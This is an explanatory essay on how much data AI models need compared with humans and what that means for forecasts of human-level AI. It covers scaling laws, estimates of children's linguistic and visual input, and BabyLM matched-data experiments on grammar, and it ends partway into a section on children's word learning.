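# Data Hunger in AI: How Much Data Machines Need to Match Human Learning, and What That Means for Forecasts of Human-Level AI

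## What the data-hunger argument says

Data hunger is machine-learning systems' need for very large amounts of training data. The models behind today's chatbots learn from trillions of words, far more than anyone reads or hears in a lifetime, while people pick up many skills from a few examples or a few hours of practice. Some researchers and commentators conclude from this contrast that human-level AI is not near. Human-level AI here means a system that can do the broad range of mental work people do about as well as they do it. Many writers use "artificial general intelligence", or AGI, for roughly the same thing.

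The models in question are neural networks, large mathematical functions full of adjustable numbers. These numbers are the parameters, and their count is the model's size. Developers train a language model in stages. In the first and largest, pretraining, the model learns to predict a huge body of text one token at a time (a token is the unit of text it reads, on average about three quarters of an English word). Other models learn from images or video in a similar way. The model's average error on data outside its training set is its loss, and lower is better. Loss falls in a regular way as models and datasets grow, and a scaling law is a formula that researchers fit to that fall. The best-known one, the Chinchilla law, takes its name from a DeepMind model and has the form

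$$L(N, D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and researchers estimate the other constants from many training runs. The middle term is the error that a bigger model would remove. The last term is the error that more data would remove, and E remains however large both become. Later training stages often use reinforcement learning, in which the system tries actions and the training procedure adjusts it according to the rewards they earn.

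Data efficiency, often called "sample efficiency" in the literature, is how little data a learner needs to reach a given level of skill. The human standard is high. Someone who sees one unfamiliar handwritten letter can usually recognise it in other people's handwriting and tell it from similar letters. "Human-like pattern recognition" is this ability to recognise and extend a pattern from few examples, in conditions that differ from those of the examples. It may not be a single ability. The essay *35 Thoughts About AGI and 1 About GPT-5* suggests that "sample efficiency" is a crude label for several entangled capabilities. If so, a system could need little data for one kind of learning and a lot for another.

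### From Frostbite to the "data black hole"

The modern argument took shape among cognitive scientists. *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (Lake, Ullman and colleagues, 2016; journal version 2017) compared people with DQN, a DeepMind system that had learned dozens of Atari games by reinforcement learning. In one of these games, Frostbite, the player hops across moving ice floes to build an igloo. DQN played for about 924 hours and a professional gamer for about two, yet DQN scored less than a tenth of what the gamer did. Improved versions reached 83% and 96% of the gamer's score but still learned slowly. One of them had reached only 19% after 116 hours, and after two hours it played hardly better than at random. In an informal trial, two of the paper's authors watched two minutes of expert play and matched the gamer within 20 minutes.

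Lake and colleagues think the difference suggests that people and networks learn different things. In their view, the networks find features that predict a label or a reward, whereas people build a model of how the game works and can use it for new goals, such as losing as fast as possible or teaching a friend. (They call the networks' way of learning "pattern recognition", using the term more narrowly than it is used above.) Their paper made no forecast. They were addressing research that tries to imitate human thinking, and they wrote that the paper had little bearing on AI that isn't inspired by it.

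In *Deep Learning*, Marcus (2018) drew on the same observation to argue that deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, would have to be supplemented by other techniques to reach general intelligence. Data hunger came first in his list of ten limits of deep learning. His example was an invented word, "schmister", meaning a sister between the ages of 10 and 21. Anyone who hears that definition can say at once whether they have one, but Marcus wrote that deep learning had no mechanism for learning from an explicit verbal definition. Current language models can apply such a definition as soon as a user types it in, through in-context learning, which means picking up a new task from the prompt with no change to the parameters. The complaint is now about the amount of training it takes to build such a model, and about skills that nobody can pass on in a prompt.

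Yarrow Bouchard applied the argument to AGI timelines in two posts on the Effective Altruism Forum, *AGI by 2032 is extremely unlikely* (October 2025) and *AI won’t achieve general intelligence through scaling* (November 2025). The November post's main example is AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the strategy game StarCraft II. AlphaStar first imitated a large collection of human games, then played itself for the equivalent of 60,000 years before it reached the game's top league. Bouchard credits a human professional with 23 years of play, a deliberate overestimate, and calculates that the human still learned more than 2,500 times faster. Bouchard holds that a system is generally intelligent only if it can learn new things quickly from a few examples, and that a large stock of slowly learned skills does not amount to general intelligence.

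The most discussed recent statement of the argument is *The data black hole at the center of AI* (Patel, 2026), a June essay by the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel. He argues that AI models have improved mainly because developers gave them more and better data, and that their learning has become only slightly more efficient. He includes reinforcement learning in this, because it manufactures data: the developer uses computation to generate many attempts at a task, keeps those that pass a check, and trains the model on them. This works only if the model already has some chance of finding a correct solution, so developers also buy worked examples from human experts, hundreds of experts or more for each skill. Unlike Bouchard, Patel thinks AI can be very valuable without learning from data as efficiently as humans do.

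### The premises

Put together from these sources, and in its strongest form, the argument runs as follows.

1. For the same skill, current methods need far more data than people do.
2. For many skills, data in that amount does not exist and nobody can make it in time.
3. The data efficiency of AI systems is not improving fast enough to change this soon.
4. General competence requires either data for every skill or the ability to learn new skills efficiently.

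Therefore human-level AI is not near.

The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject a premise. Premise 4 allows two routes. Premises 1 and 2 rule out the first, and premise 3 rules out the second. The four premises rest on very different kinds of evidence.

The most quoted figure for premise 1 is the exposure ratio, the data a model was trained on divided by the data a person has received. Patel puts it at close to a million for language. The ratio is a weak guide to how much data a model needs to match a person, because a large model also gains knowledge of law, chemistry and dozens of languages that no single person has. Better evidence comes from comparing how much data each learner used to reach the same skill, as the Frostbite comparison tries to do, or from giving a model about as much data as a person gets and comparing the results (a matched-data test).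 Both methods require deciding what counts as the person's data. Patel notes that a teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*, a post on the forum LessWrong, replies that the teenager is adding a last round of training to roughly two decades of pretraining. Patel answers that the self-driving companies have used at least a thousand times more data even if all those years count.

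Assessing premise 2 requires knowing how much text people have written, how many recordings exist of people doing a given job, what it costs to commission more, and whether synthetic data, which a model or a program generates, can substitute for the rest. Bouchard points to psychotherapy, where privacy prevents nearly all sessions from being recorded. The trade in expert examples that Patel describes shows how much data each skill takes, but it also shows that companies can buy the data they need for common office tasks.

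Premise 3 depends on trends over time, but the available trends mostly track computation rather than data. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, trained small language models on combinations of training recipes and text collections from 2019 to 2025 and scored them on ten fairly easy tests. Over those years, better recipes cut the computation needed for a given score by a factor of 3.7, and better text cut it by a factor of 12. If model size and amount of text shrink in step, a 3.7-fold cut in computation means about half as much text. By this rough conversion, better recipes would barely narrow a data gap of a factor of thousands. The larger gain, from better text, came mostly from selecting more strictly from the same scrape of the web, which Patel and Han describe as using up a finite stock. Their models were tiny, however, and they warn that many improvements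 help only at larger scale.

Other estimates of progress are higher, and they disagree with one another. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in the field, reports that the computation needed for a given capability falls severalfold every year, possibly tenfold or more. It tentatively attributes most of this to better data. The LessWrong post *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* estimates a reduction by a factor of about 1.6 a year with data and model size held fixed.

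Patel argues from the scaling law that building bigger models can also raise data efficiency, but only by a limited amount. Even an infinitely large model would remove only the middle term of the formula, and with the Chinchilla constants that would cut the data needed for the same loss by a factor of about ten.

Whether premise 4 holds depends partly on how general intelligence is defined. If it means fast learning, as it nearly does for Bouchard, the premise is hard to dispute, but the conclusion then allows for machines that do most human work without being generally intelligent. If the premise is a claim about work, it needs evidence about how much of a day's work training could not cover in advance, and how far training on many skills carries over to new ones. Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, argued that no job could be automated with a predefined set of skills,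 because the tasks change from one day to the next even for the same person. His June essay, six months later, took a less strict view: the answer depends on the job, and wasteful training can still pay because a company spreads its cost over billions of uses. The later view is easier to defend, and it makes premise 4 a matter of degree.

### The supply version and the diagnostic version

The premises combine two worries that people often fail to distinguish. In the supply version, the data will run out or, for most skills, never existed. In the diagnostic version, current systems need more data than people because they lack something that helps people learn, and machines will fall short until somebody finds out what it is.

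Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, argues that a shortage of data could hold AI back even if its learning methods lack no essential ingredient. For most tasks, he writes, the written record contains descriptions and advice but not the steps someone took to do the task. Programming is the exception because the code people leave behind is the work itself. No such archive exists for closing an investment round or negotiating with an armed group, and even a learner a thousand times more efficient gains nothing if there is no relevant data. One objection is that people also start these jobs without an archive and learn as they go, so a machine with human data efficiency could do the same. Reed doubts that anyone could design such a learner without a wide range of real problems to test it on, though he admits that his case is partly a guess. Even if he is right, his argument makes progress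 depend on putting AI to work throughout the economy. That is a reason to expect delay, but Reed says he does not think superintelligence is impossible.

AlphaStar, by contrast, had no shortage of data once it began playing StarCraft against itself, because a computer can run the game any number of times. It still learned thousands of times more slowly than people. Handwritten digits are a similar case. The standard collection has 6,000 training examples of each digit, enough for the best networks to come very close to human accuracy. Lake and colleagues argued that the networks had still learned something poorer than people do, since a person who knows a character can also draw it, break it into strokes and invent others in the same style.

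Those who favour the diagnostic version disagree about why people need less data than machines. Lake and colleagues point to people's early grasp of objects and other minds, their building of causal models, and their habit of composing new ideas from old parts. Patel suggests that evolution found better settings and goals for learning, and that people are "on a different scaling curve altogether". The essay *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* considers active learning, in which children choose what to explore and ask. In theory this could explain the whole gap, but the essay finds the data children actually choose unimpressive.

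On another reading, machines lack nothing essential to human learning. A reviewer told Lake and colleagues that their comparisons of people with DQN were unfair, because people come to a new game with years of related experience and DQN had none. They agreed, and replied that their point was that people never start from scratch. This concedes a good deal, because a learner's prior, meaning what it assumes before it sees the data in question, can come from earlier learning as well as from birth. If earlier learning supplies most of the human advantage, pretraining may be an expensive way of giving machines the same kind of advantage.

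The two versions are independent, so a result that refutes one can leave the other intact. A model that matched a child after training on only as much data as a child gets would refute the diagnostic version, but it would not supply missing data such as transcripts of therapy sessions. Synthetic data that worked for every skill would end the shortage, but machines would still learn as inefficiently as before. Sceptics disagree about whether that inefficiency would still matter. Marcus allowed that with infinite data and computation "there might be little need for any other technique", so for him the missing ingredient matters because data is finite. Bouchard would not accept even unlimited data as a remedy, because opponents, tools and workplaces keep changing and a system that learns slowly would always be training for conditions that had already passed.

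## How much data people and AI models receive

Patel's exposure ratio of close to a million for language depends on which person and model are compared, and even more on whether only words count as data. A child hears far fewer words than a model is trained on but also sees a great deal, and by some counts receives more data than the model.

### Words

In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel assumes that a person hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour. At 15 waking hours a day, that makes 30,000 words a day, about 11 million a year and just under 200 million by age 18. Patel gives the total as 200 million tokens, though 200 million words would be closer to 270 million tokens. The difference hardly matters here, because AI models receive tens of thousands of times as much data as a person does.

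Developmental psychologists estimate how many words children hear by extrapolating from samples. In *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning* (2026), the Stanford psychologist Michael Frank gives a range of 100,000 to a million words a month, with an approximate upper limit of 30 to 40 million words by age three. His earlier article, *Bridging the data gap between children and large language models* (2023), extends the estimates to age 20. At a million words a month, a child hears 60 million words by age five and over 200 million by age 20. Reading two or three books a week for 10 to 15 years adds roughly 10 million words a year, for a total of up to 400 million. A child who hears 100,000 words a month reaches 6 million by age five and, without much reading, about 30 million by age 20.

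BabyLM, a competition in which teams train language models on small amounts of text, assumes that a person takes in roughly 100 million words by age 13, which is near the top of Frank's range. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*, the LessWrong post that disputes the usual comparisons, cites recordings of children under four. These suggest a few million adult words a year, and so only tens of millions by age 12, which would put the usual figures for human intake on the high side.

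Some AI developers publish the size of their training sets. The LessWrong post lists four openly available models from 2024 and 2025: DeepSeek-V3 with 14.8 trillion tokens, Meta's Llama 3.1 with 15 trillion, Alibaba's Qwen 3 with 36 trillion and Meta's Llama 4 Scout with 40 trillion. Figures from 2026 are rougher. In *World Models*, an April lecture, the neural network pioneer Yann LeCun (2026) takes 30 trillion tokens as typical, while Patel gives a range of tens to hundreds of trillions for the most advanced models. Many companies keep the number secret, so the top of Patel's range is an outsider's estimate.

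The table divides three corpus sizes by three figures for human intake. The intake figures are Patel's 200 million tokens and Frank's low and high totals for a 20-year-old, converted at three quarters of a word per token.

| Training corpus | Low intake (30 million words) | Patel's figure (200 million tokens) | High intake (400 million words) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 trillion tokens | 250,000 | 50,000 | 19,000 |
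| 40 trillion tokens | 1,000,000 | 200,000 | 75,000 |
| 100 trillion tokens | 2,500,000 | 500,000 | 190,000 |

Patel's own figure of 200 million tokens for a person gives an exposure ratio of 50,000 to 500,000, so "close to a million" is above the whole range. A ratio of a million would require a corpus of 200 trillion tokens, five times the size of Llama 4 Scout's. A corpus of 40 trillion tokens would give that ratio for a person who heard and read little, but Patel is describing someone who hears and reads much more. For the four published corpora, his figure gives a ratio between about 75,000 and 200,000. The difference is still enormous, and no plausible correction to the word counts removes it.

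### What a child sees

LeCun has argued for years that counting words misses most of a child's data. LeCun (2024), in *Objective-Driven AI*, a lecture at Harvard, made the case with a calculation that people still quote. The two optic nerves together have about 2 million fibres. He assumed that each carries 10 bytes a second, and that a four-year-old has been awake for 16,000 hours, or 57.6 million seconds:

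$$2\times10^{6}\ \text{fibres}\times 10\ \text{bytes/s}\times 5.76\times10^{7}\ \text{s}\approx 1.15\times10^{15}\ \text{bytes}$$

That is about 1.15 petabytes. He assumed the language model was trained on 10 trillion tokens at two bytes each, or 20 terabytes, so the child had received more than 50 times as much data. By his figures, a child receives as much data as the model in about 300 waking hours. LeCun concluded that text doesn't provide enough information for human-level AI, and that machines will have to learn how the world works from video and other sensory data. The calculation also casts doubt on the first premise of the data-hunger argument. If the child has received more data than the model, the child's quick learning may owe less to efficiency than it seems.

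LeCun's newer figures reduce the child's lead from more than fifty to one to about 1.3 to one. In slides from September 2025, LeCun (2025) assumes that each fibre carries one byte a second instead of ten, and that the model receives 30 trillion tokens of three bytes each. The April 2026 lecture repeats these figures, which give the child about 115 terabytes and the model 90. Most of the change comes from the lower fibre rate, and the rest from the larger corpus and the extra byte per token. The slides still conclude that a four-year-old has seen more data than a language model. With Llama 4 Scout's 40 trillion tokens, however, the same method gives the model 120 terabytes, slightly more than the child.

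The LessWrong post makes its own correction to the 2024 version, starting from laboratory measurements. Koch and colleagues (2006) measured how much information the output cells of guinea-pig retinas transmit while the animal's eye receives natural-looking scenes. From this they estimated that a human retina, with about a million such cells, sends out roughly 10 million bits a second. That is 10 bits per fibre, where LeCun had 10 bytes, or 80 bits. The post then makes an allowance for the overlap between the two eyes. Since both see mostly the same scene, it adds only 20% for the second eye. Taking 200 million waking seconds up to the age of 12, it arrives at

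$$1.2\times10^{7}\ \text{bits/s}\times 2\times10^{8}\ \text{s}= 2.4\times10^{15}\ \text{bits}\approx 300\ \text{terabytes}$$

The post compares the child's visual input with a corpus of 40 trillion tokens. Stored at 16 bits a token, the corpus fills 80 terabytes, and the child's visual input is about four times that. But text is predictable and can be compressed a great deal. The post assumes that each character carries about one bit of information and that a token is about four characters long, which reduces the corpus to 20 terabytes. The child then has 15 times as much. The second comparison is fairer because the retinal figure also estimates information rather than storage space. Hearing, touch and the other senses might double the child's total.

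The least reliable number in this calculation is the rate per fibre. The review article *Artificial Visual Information Produced by Retinal Prostheses* reports 21 bits a second for one group of guinea-pig cells and 13 for another, which is reasonably close to the post's 10. In rabbits, cells responding to flashing spots transmitted about two or three bits a second. Flashing spots are a poor substitute for everyday scenes, so the guinea-pig figures are probably the better guide to ordinary vision, but they still come from another species. The estimate could easily be off by a factor of two or three in either direction. With an error of that size, the child's visual input would still be larger than the text corpus in most versions of the comparison, though not by the margin LeCun first claimed.

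### Why the unit matters

A large language model has received tens or hundreds of thousands of times as many words as a person. But a 12-year-old has received several times as much data as the model if we count the bits leaving the eye. Both can be true because a bit of retinal output is very different from a bit of text. Most of what the eye transmits in one second repeats what it transmitted the second before, while text contains only the small part of what a writer saw that seemed worth telling.

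The total also depends on where in the visual system one counts. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, LeCun described his original petabyte as information that had reached the child's visual cortex, the first part of the brain's outer layer to process signals from the eyes. The neuroscience review *The restless brain* gives far lower figures for that stage. It estimates that about 10 billion bits a second fall on the retina, a million leave it, and only 10,000 reach the layer of the cortex that receives visual signals. It puts conscious awareness at 100 bits a second or less. The table applies these rates to 200 million waking seconds and compares each total with the 20 terabytes of information in a 40-trillion-token corpus.

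| Where one counts | Bits per second | Total by age 12 | Compared with the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arriving at the retina | 10 billion | 250 petabytes | 12,500 times as much |
| Leaving the retina, LessWrong post's estimate | 12 million | 300 terabytes | 15 times as much |
| Leaving the retina, *The restless brain* | 1 million | 25 terabytes | about the same |
| Arriving in the visual cortex | 10,000 | 250 gigabytes | one eightieth |
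| Conscious awareness | 100 | 2.5 gigabytes | one eight-thousandth |

The two estimates for the optic nerve differ by more than a factor of ten. By the higher one, the child receives much more data than the text contains, and by the lower one, roughly the same amount. Further along the visual pathway, the child receives less. Treating either the optic nerve or the cortex as the "true" place to count would be arbitrary. Counting at the cortex leaves out the retina's compression, which is part of how a person processes the world, and a camera-fed model has to do the equivalent work.

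Estimates in tokens also disagree. Patel puts everything a person senses from birth to adulthood at tens to hundreds of billions of tokens, so a model trained on 40 trillion tokens would still have received hundreds of times as much data. The LessWrong post claims that the same experience, measured in tokens of the kind a model of text and images would use, plausibly matches or exceeds the largest corpora. The two estimates assume very different kinds of token. A hundred billion tokens spread over 18 years of waking life come to about 280 a second. To match 40 trillion by the age of 12, a child would have to take in 200,000 a second. A video token holds no fixed amount of information, because a model's designers decide how finely to divide the picture. At Patel's rate, each token would stand for some 40,000 bits of retinal output, while a text token carries about four bits of information.

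An ideal measure would count only the information that helps a learner acquire a given skill, but nobody knows how to measure that for a childhood. LeCun's own research programme rests on the assumption that this useful information is a small share of the total. The systems he favours learn to predict a summary of what comes next in a video and to ignore details that are irrelevant or impossible to predict. If most of the visual stream is such detail, the raw byte count overstates how much useful information a child receives.

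### People who see or hear less

Patel argues that blind people and deaf people have the same general intelligence as everyone else, so the billions of extra sensory tokens cannot be what makes humans intelligent. Steven Byrnes, who writes about neuroscience and AI, makes the same point in a comment on the LessWrong post and extends it to deafblind people. By his recollection, vision supplies more than 99% of the sensory data that reaches the brain, and vision and hearing together supply more than 99.5%. Yet he writes that people blind from birth and deafblind people are about as capable as others, except at tasks that directly involve the missing sense.

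If Byrnes's percentages are right and vision's 300 terabytes are 99% of a sighted 12-year-old's total, a blind child receives about 3 terabytes, less than a sixth of the information in the text corpus, and a deafblind child receives about half of that. Both would have received far less data than the model, by the same measure that put the sighted child 15 times ahead. But Byrnes says that he has not checked the percentages and that the method of counting is controversial. According to a guess in the post he was commenting on, the other senses together might add as much data as vision, in which case a blind child would lose only about half of the total. The argument from blindness is strong on Byrnes's estimate but much weaker on the post's. The argument from deafblindness depends less on which estimate is right, because deafblind children lose both of the senses that, according to Byrnes,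 carry nearly all of the data.

Neither writer cites studies of how blind or deafblind people develop, though the claim that blindness does not prevent general intelligence is hard to dispute. Patel's claim that deaf people who rely on signing and reading take in far fewer than 200 million language tokens is less well supported. He does not estimate how much signed language they receive, and a child in a signing family may receive a lot.

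The evidence counts against the idea that people learn quickly because they take in so much visual data, but it doesn't show that experience of the world is unimportant. A blind child still handles objects, moves around, hears people talk about what is happening and gets answers to questions. Frank lists sensory experience and social interaction among the possible reasons why children need so little language, and blindness removes only part of the first. A deafblind child receives less sensory data, but touch still connects words with things. A text-only model has no such connection, however many tokens it is trained on. The kind of data may therefore matter even if the amount does not.

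Byrnes adds that anyone who counts a sighted person's visual data must also count the model's. The best-known models now take in images as well as text, but the usual comparison leaves out their visual training data. Byrnes doesn't know how many bytes this would add but guesses that it is a lot. According to LeCun's slides, V-JEPA 2, a system that learns from unlabelled video, trained on a million hours of it. That is more than 60 times the 16,000 hours a four-year-old has been awake, and 18 times the waking life of a 12-year-old. V-JEPA 2 is not a language model, so its hours of video should not be counted alongside Llama's tokens, and a child, unlike V-JEPA 2, chooses where to look and can touch what it sees. Still, LeCun considers today's robots nowhere near as intelligent as a cat, which suggests that more hours of video alone will not close the gap.

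### Why exposure is not need

Even if everyone agreed on the unit and the person, the exposure ratio would be a poor measure of how much data a model needs, because the model and the person have learned different things. LeCun himself complains in his lecture that AI can write code, pass the bar exam and win medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad but cannot clear a dinner table. The breadth of a model's knowledge inflates the ratio. When Patel divides the whole corpus by what one person has heard and read, he counts every Portuguese court judgment and chemistry patent in it as data the model needed to learn ordinary English. Dividing again by the number of subjects would not fix this, because a model may learn something about argument from the court judgments that also helps it elsewhere, and nobody knows how much of a corpus any one skill depends on.

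The ratio also depends on how much text and computation developers have and how they choose to use them. In 2023 Frank estimated the gap at 1,000 to 100,000 times, using models such as GPT-3, for which he gave a corpus of 500 billion tokens. With Patel's figure of 200 million tokens for a person, the ratio is 2,500 for GPT-3 and 200,000 for Llama 4 Scout. This 80-fold increase came from developers using more text and computation to make models that know more, not from models becoming worse at learning. The LessWrong post adds that fresh text was so plentiful that companies had little reason to get more out of each document.

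Frank also notes that researchers often give models and children different tests. Models face complicated reasoning problems, while children get simple tasks and a lot of help, which may explain some of the apparent gap. He still expects a gap under fairer testing, because human adults passed most of the tests used on language models in 2023 after encountering far less language. This is a better argument than the raw ratio, since it at least compares people and models on the same test. It shows that 400 million words, together with whatever else people bring, are enough for a human to pass, but not how few words the model would have needed.

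Both numbers in the ratio are upper limits on the data a learner needed for a skill it has. A model needed at most its whole corpus, and perhaps only a small part. People may also receive more than they need. Frank notes that a child who hears a tenth as much speech as another will still be able to work out the rules of a new board game at school, so the child who hears more probably had more language than the skill required. If both learners received more than they needed, by unknown amounts, the true ratio could be smaller or larger than the exposure ratio. For skills that a model still lacks after training, such as clearing the table, the data it has seen is instead a lower limit on what its method of learning would need, assuming that more data of the same kind would help at all.

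Matched-data tests avoid part of this problem, but the results differ by skill. Feng, Tan and Frank (2026), in *Baby Scale*, trained small language models on up to 2.8 million tokens of transcribed speech from children's homes. The models' grasp of grammar improved clearly with more speech, but they did no better than guessing on a test of basic world knowledge. A single ratio for "language" therefore averages over skills that need very different amounts of data.

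## Language learned from a child's amount of words

BabyLM, a yearly competition since 2023, is the best-known matched-data test for language. It bears on an old dispute in linguistics. Children master the grammar of their language within a few years, from whatever speech they happen to hear. In the 1960s Noam Chomsky argued that they could do so only because inborn constraints limit the grammars they consider, an argument linguists call the poverty of the stimulus. Language models have no such constraints built in, so a model that learned grammar as well as a child, from as many words, would be evidence against Chomsky's argument and, at least for grammar, against the diagnostic version of the data-hunger argument. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, September 2026) compared the best entries from the first three competitions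 with similar experiments.

### How the challenge works

In the main tracks, teams train a model on at most 10 million or at most 100 million words. The organisers assume a 13-year-old has taken in roughly the larger amount. They supply a mixture of transcribed speech and written text, but teams may use their own data instead. Other tracks add images or let a small model learn from a larger one, and the 2026 edition has a track for English, Dutch and Chinese.

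*Once Upon a Time* (Mayer Martins, Bashir and colleagues, 2025) lists the tests for scoring models in the 2025 edition. Nine use the model as it comes out of training, and seven first train it further for the task. Besides grammar, they cover everyday knowledge, keeping track of where things are in a story, and how well a model's predictions match people's reading speed.

The main grammar test is BLiMP, the Benchmark of Linguistic Minimal Pairs. It has 67,000 pairs of sentences from 12 areas of grammar. The two sentences differ in one detail, which makes one of them ungrammatical:

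- Mary likes her bike.
- Mary like her bike.

The model earns a point for each pair in which it gives the grammatical sentence a higher probability than the ungrammatical one. Guessing would score 50%. Twenty adults judged 335 pairs each. Individuals chose the grammatical sentence nearly 90% of the time, and their pooled judgements were right 96% of the time. Bazin and colleagues treat a score close to 90% as human level. They think adults are a fair standard even for a test of child learning, because several studies suggest that children process grammar like adults by the age of five, after hearing about 50 million words.

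### What the small models learn

The table gives BLiMP scores from the retrospective. GPT-2 is a 2019 design from OpenAI that predicts each word from the words before it. BERT-type models learn by filling in hidden words, using the text on both sides.

| Model | 10 million words | 100 million words |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 66% | 75% |
| MiniBERTa | 73% | 80% |
| ELC-BERT, 2023 winner | 80% | 85% |
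| GPT-BERT, 2024 winner | 71% or 81% | 86% |
| Best 2025 entries | 71% | 77% |

The retrospective's text and table give different figures for GPT-BERT at 10 million words. Bazin and colleagues conclude that no model trained on 100 million words or fewer consistently reaches human level on any of the grammar tests they examined. GPT-BERT comes within a few points of an individual adult on BLiMP, but small models do much worse on harder constructions.

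Much of the learning happens below 10 million words. MiniBERTa scored 59% after a million words and 73% after ten million, and the next 90 million added only seven points. This looks like good data efficiency, but it also means that more text of the same sort does little to correct a model's remaining errors. Bazin and colleagues report that models that did badly on a construction after 10 million words mostly still did badly after 100 million.

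Changes to the model and its training task helped most. ELC-BERT scored higher after 10 million words than GPT-2 did after 100 million, so on this test a better design more than made up for having a tenth of the data. ELC-BERT lets each layer of the network use the output of all earlier layers, and GPT-BERT combines filling in gaps with predicting the next word. The best 2025 entries built on GPT-BERT and hid easily predicted words less often during training. Their lower scores may partly reflect a new limit of ten epochs, or complete passes through the training text; earlier editions had no limit. The gains from these design changes are evidence against the third premise of the data-hunger argument, that data efficiency is improving too slowly, though a gain on one grammar test at this scale may not carry over to a large chatbot.

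Many teams tried to imitate the order in which children meet language by training models on easy text before hard text. They measured difficulty by sentence length, variety of vocabulary or the depth of a sentence's grammatical structure, but none of these orderings consistently improved results. Teams had more success when the order depended on the model's responses during training, such as how strongly each text changed the model's predictions, but nobody has shown that children's input follows such an order.

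The kind of text had no consistent effect. GPT-2 models scored 61% on BLiMP whether they were trained on 4.3 million words of conversation with children or 4.3 million words of Wikipedia. On a harder test, models did better with a child-like mixture than with Wikipedia. Bazin and colleagues take this inconsistency as a sign that models and children learn in different ways, since a good model of a child should respond to the kind of speech children get. But researchers disagree about how much children themselves depend on speech addressed to them, which weakens the inference. Among the Tsimane, for example, adults seldom speak directly to small children.

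### Harder grammar

Chomsky's argument rests on constructions that children rarely hear. For example, to turn "Mary who doesn't like her car does like her bike" into a question, English speakers move the auxiliary verb of the main clause to the front and say "Does Mary who doesn't like her car like her bike?" A learner who thought the rule was to move the first auxiliary verb would say "Doesn't Mary who like her car does like her bike?" Most of the questions a child hears fit both rules, so they do not show which one is right.

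Yedetore and colleagues (2023) trained two kinds of network on 9.6 million words of conversation with children. One followed the correct rule for forming questions in only 26% of cases, and the other in only 15%. Yang and colleagues (2026) built a test from question formation and three other constructions that children learn early. GPT-2 models scored 65% on the test after training on 10 million words and 69% after 50 million, but they stayed close to chance on questions.

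Bazin and colleagues conclude from these results that language models have not refuted Chomsky's argument, contrary to what several linguists and psychologists have claimed. They also do not think the models have proved him right. The failure of some networks to learn a rule from 50 million words does not show that every learner without inborn grammar would fail. But it does show that standard networks need more data than children to learn these constructions, which is the strongest support for premise 1 in the BabyLM results.

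A common objection is that the probability a model gives a sentence is not a judgement of its grammar. A person can reject "Mary like her bike" on its own, whereas the model only has to give it a lower probability than "Mary likes her bike". Leivada and colleagues (2024) argue that this holds people to a much higher standard. A sentence's probability also depends heavily on its meaning, so "The dog barked" is likelier than "The dog resigned" even though both are grammatical. Hu and colleagues (2026) accept this but argue that comparing two sentences with the same meaning largely removes the problem.

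Even if the objection is right, it doesn't narrow the gap between models and children, because producing a correct form is harder than ranking it above a wrong one. Saldaña Ulloa (2026), in *Reading Without a Reader*, points out that if the two forms are single tokens, a model that would write the correct one must also rank it higher, but a model that ranks it higher wouldn't necessarily write it. BLiMP is therefore a lenient test, and GPT-BERT's score of 86% may overstate its ability. BLiMP might still be unfair to models by using words absent from their training data, but the GPT-2 models trained on conversation with children also scored 61% on Zorro, a similar test that uses only words common in speech to children.

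### The same score from 2,300 times as much text

The BabyLM scores also show how far exposure and need can differ. Saldaña Ulloa ran BLiMP on Pythia, a family of openly available models that all trained on about 300 billion tokens, or 230 billion words. The version with 160 million parameters scored 74.4%. BabyLM's GPT-2 model has a similar design and 124 million parameters, and it scored 75% after training on 100 million words. Pythia had received 2,300 times as much text and did no better. (BabyLM's model went through its text ten times, so if repetitions count, the factor is 230.)

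The two scores come from different testing programs, so a difference of a few points would mean little. Larger Pythia models did better after training on the same amount of text, scoring 80.5% at 410 million parameters and 82.4% at 1.4 billion. The smallest Pythia model has roughly as many parameters as BabyLM's GPT-2 but has to fit a far wider range of writing into them, which may hurt its grammar. GPT-BERT scored higher than all three Pythia models, though filling in gaps gives it an advantage on a test made of complete sentences.

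Saldaña Ulloa counts all 300 billion training tokens as necessary for Pythia's competence and puts that total three to four orders of magnitude above what a child receives, while calling the comparison illustrative. But if a similar model reaches the same score with 100 million words, most of those tokens were not needed for that level of grammar. They may have taught Pythia other things that BLiMP does not test. None of these models reaches the adult score, so the comparison does not show how many words a model would need for fully human grammar.

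### Models of single households

BabyLM's text comes from many sources, while a child learns mostly from one home. In their study of speech recorded in children's homes, Feng and colleagues also trained a separate model for each of 20 families. Each family supplied 142,000 tokens on average, and the GPT-2 models trained on one family's speech averaged 55% on Zorro. Training on all 20 families' speech together, 2.8 million tokens, raised the score to 67%. Scores differed by several points even between families with similar amounts of speech, so something besides quantity also affected them.

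Feng and colleagues suspect that these models did no better than guessing on world knowledge because talk at home contains too little information about the wider world. They also trained models on up to 200 million words of adult-child conversations invented by OpenAI's GPT-4, and these models improved steadily on every test, including the one for world knowledge. By one estimate, a three-year-old has heard about 20 million words, at least seven times as many as the recordings of all 20 families contain, so the results from those recordings don't show that a toddler learns more from the same input.

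In a follow-up, *Specialization, Diversity, and Scaling in Child-Scale Language Models*, Feng and Frank (2026) controlled the amount of speech by training each of 144 models on 100,000 words from the surroundings of one of 16 children. They then tested every model on new speech from all 16 homes. A model gave the words people said about 1.7 times as much probability in the home its training data came from as in other homes. About 95% of this advantage came from words that were not in the model's training data, such as names, household terms and words for rare objects, which made up only 6% of the words in the test. A simple program that counts sequences of up to five words found nearly the same pattern of similarity between homes, so the pattern is not evidence that the networks learned anything deeper.

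Feng and Frank then kept the total at 100,000 words but drew them from one, three, ten or eighteen children. Speech from more children made the models better at predicting speech from all the homes combined, but it did not clearly improve their grammar. This fits the Pythia comparison, in which a model of similar size trained on far more and far broader text had no better grammar.

### Children learn faster as they go

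Word learning gives more direct evidence of what children do differently. In his August 2026 preprint, Frank analysed the vocabularies of 1,841 children aged 8 to 36 months who were learning English, Norwegian or Japanese. Each child's parents had completed a standard checklist at least three times, ticking the words the child said.

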